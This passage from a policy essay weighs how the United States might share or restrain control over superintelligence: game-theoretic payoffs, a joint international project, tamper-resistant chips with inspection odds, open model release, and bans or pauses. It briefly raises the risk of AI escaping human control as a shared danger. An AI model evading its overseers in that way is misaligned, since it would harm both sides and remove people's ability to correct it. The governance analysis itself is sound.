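The United States has the most to lose from sharing control because it is ahead. Suppose it has a 70 per cent chance of winning a race for superintelligence and values winning at 100, sharing control at 50 and losing at 0. Racing is then worth 70 to the United States, so it would refuse to share. A rival with the same values and a 30 per cent chance of winning would agree to share, because racing is worth only 30 to it.

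The answer can change if racing might let AI escape human control, which would hurt both sides. If the United States scores that outcome as −100 and thinks sharing would avoid it, sharing is better once the risk from racing exceeds about 12 per cent. If sharing still carried a 5 per cent risk, the risk from racing would have to exceed about 16 per cent. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) similarly finds that shared risks such as misalignment could create conditions for cooperation. So American leaders might agree to share control if they believed the more worried half of AI researchers, or if they expected to lose the lead anyway.

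### A joint international project

*Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposes a worldwide cap on compute and a Multinational AGI Consortium that would put advanced AI under democratic oversight. Rendall and colleagues compare proposals for an international monopoly on advanced AI to the 1946 American plan for atomic energy, which the Soviet Union rejected.

Washington would have to share its companies' secrets and accept that other governments could outvote it, or at least delay it. It could keep more control at first by holding a majority of the votes. When the United States and its partners set up the satellite organisation Intelsat in 1964, the American member held about 61 per cent of the votes, a share that later fell. In return for sharing control in a similar way, Washington could ask for guaranteed supplies of Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese chips, and its allies would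 have less reason to build alternatives.

A project limited to allies would be easier to agree on, but China would still fear it. Including China would make theft easier and require much more trust. Either version would concentrate power in one place, so its members would need protection against whoever ran it.

### Chips that enforce an agreement

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest building the agreement into AI chips. Each chip would have a second processor that could prove what the chip had done and prevent it from breaking agreed rules. They think governments could use such chips to guarantee a balance of power or one another's sovereignty, as well as to enforce safety rules. For example, two powers might agree that neither could train a model above a certain size without the other's approval.

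Rival governments would worry about hidden flaws in each other's designs. Aarne and Petrie propose passing everything through two processors, one from each bloc, and locking the device if their outputs differ. Each bloc could also build its own protective casing, with one fitted inside the other. Inspectors from both blocs would watch the factories and take apart a random sample of the finished devices.

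At this stage, inspectors who tested one device in 1,000 would have a 63 per cent chance of catching someone who had tampered with 1,000 devices, but only a 1 per cent chance of catching someone who had tampered with ten. A single compromised device might be enough to copy a powerful model, so the system would be better at preventing a large secret training run than theft. Governments would also have to register or replace the powerful chips that already exist.

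The United States would have to let China help design and inspect the chips that American companies depend on, and give up any advantage the rules forbade. It might accept this to remove China's reason for a preventive attack, since rules built into hardware are harder to break than the pledges of restraint that Patell and Guest discuss. But such rules are also hard to correct, and Patell and Guest warn that a method for locking in AI behaviour indefinitely could preserve badly chosen or malicious principles as easily as good ones.

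### Wide access

Governments could also try to prevent domination by giving many people powerful AI. The United States could let its companies publish their models, or guarantee foreign customers a service that Washington could not cut off. Publishing would spread control most widely, but nobody could recall a dangerous model afterwards. A guaranteed service would spread the benefits but leave most of the control with the supplier.

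Both options would require Washington to give up leverage, which it might do to win customers from free Chinese models and to reassure allies. The case for publishing depends on whether AI helps defenders as much as attackers. MacAskill and Moorhouse give a reason for caution: a swarm of drones currently costs much less to build and operate than to defend against. Washington could therefore begin with models for finding and repairing software flaws, or give defenders new models some months before everyone else.

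### A ban or a pause

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contains a draft treaty that would halt dangerous AI development worldwide. The draft borrows from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. The United States would have to stop while it was ahead and trust inspectors to catch anyone who continued in secret.

In *Idea: the intelligence explosion convention*, MacAskill (2026) asks for much less. Experts would agree in advance on technical tests that mark the start of an intelligence explosion. Once a panel confirmed that AI had passed them, the United States would pause frontier development for one month and call an international convention to decide how to govern what came next. By then, advanced AI could help the delegates deliberate. The pause would use up about a seventh of a seven-month US lead, or less if China paused too. But a month is very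 little time to negotiate a new world order, and a leader in the middle of an intelligence explosion would be unusually tempted to continue.

ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that the tech industry split in September over calls for a coordinated slowdown, as fears grew that AI could evade human control. The Trump administration has resisted such calls, partly for fear of losing ground to competitors. A serious accident might change its position, as happens in the scenario The Corked Bottle. There, both powers sign a treaty but secretly continue developing AI, because neither can check what the other is doing.

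A ban would also become harder to enforce over time. Rendall and colleagues expect that better methods will eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Governments would then have to monitor ordinary computers as well as large data centres. A permanent ban could therefore require worldwide surveillance, and whoever ran it would have some of the lasting control that the ban was meant to prevent.
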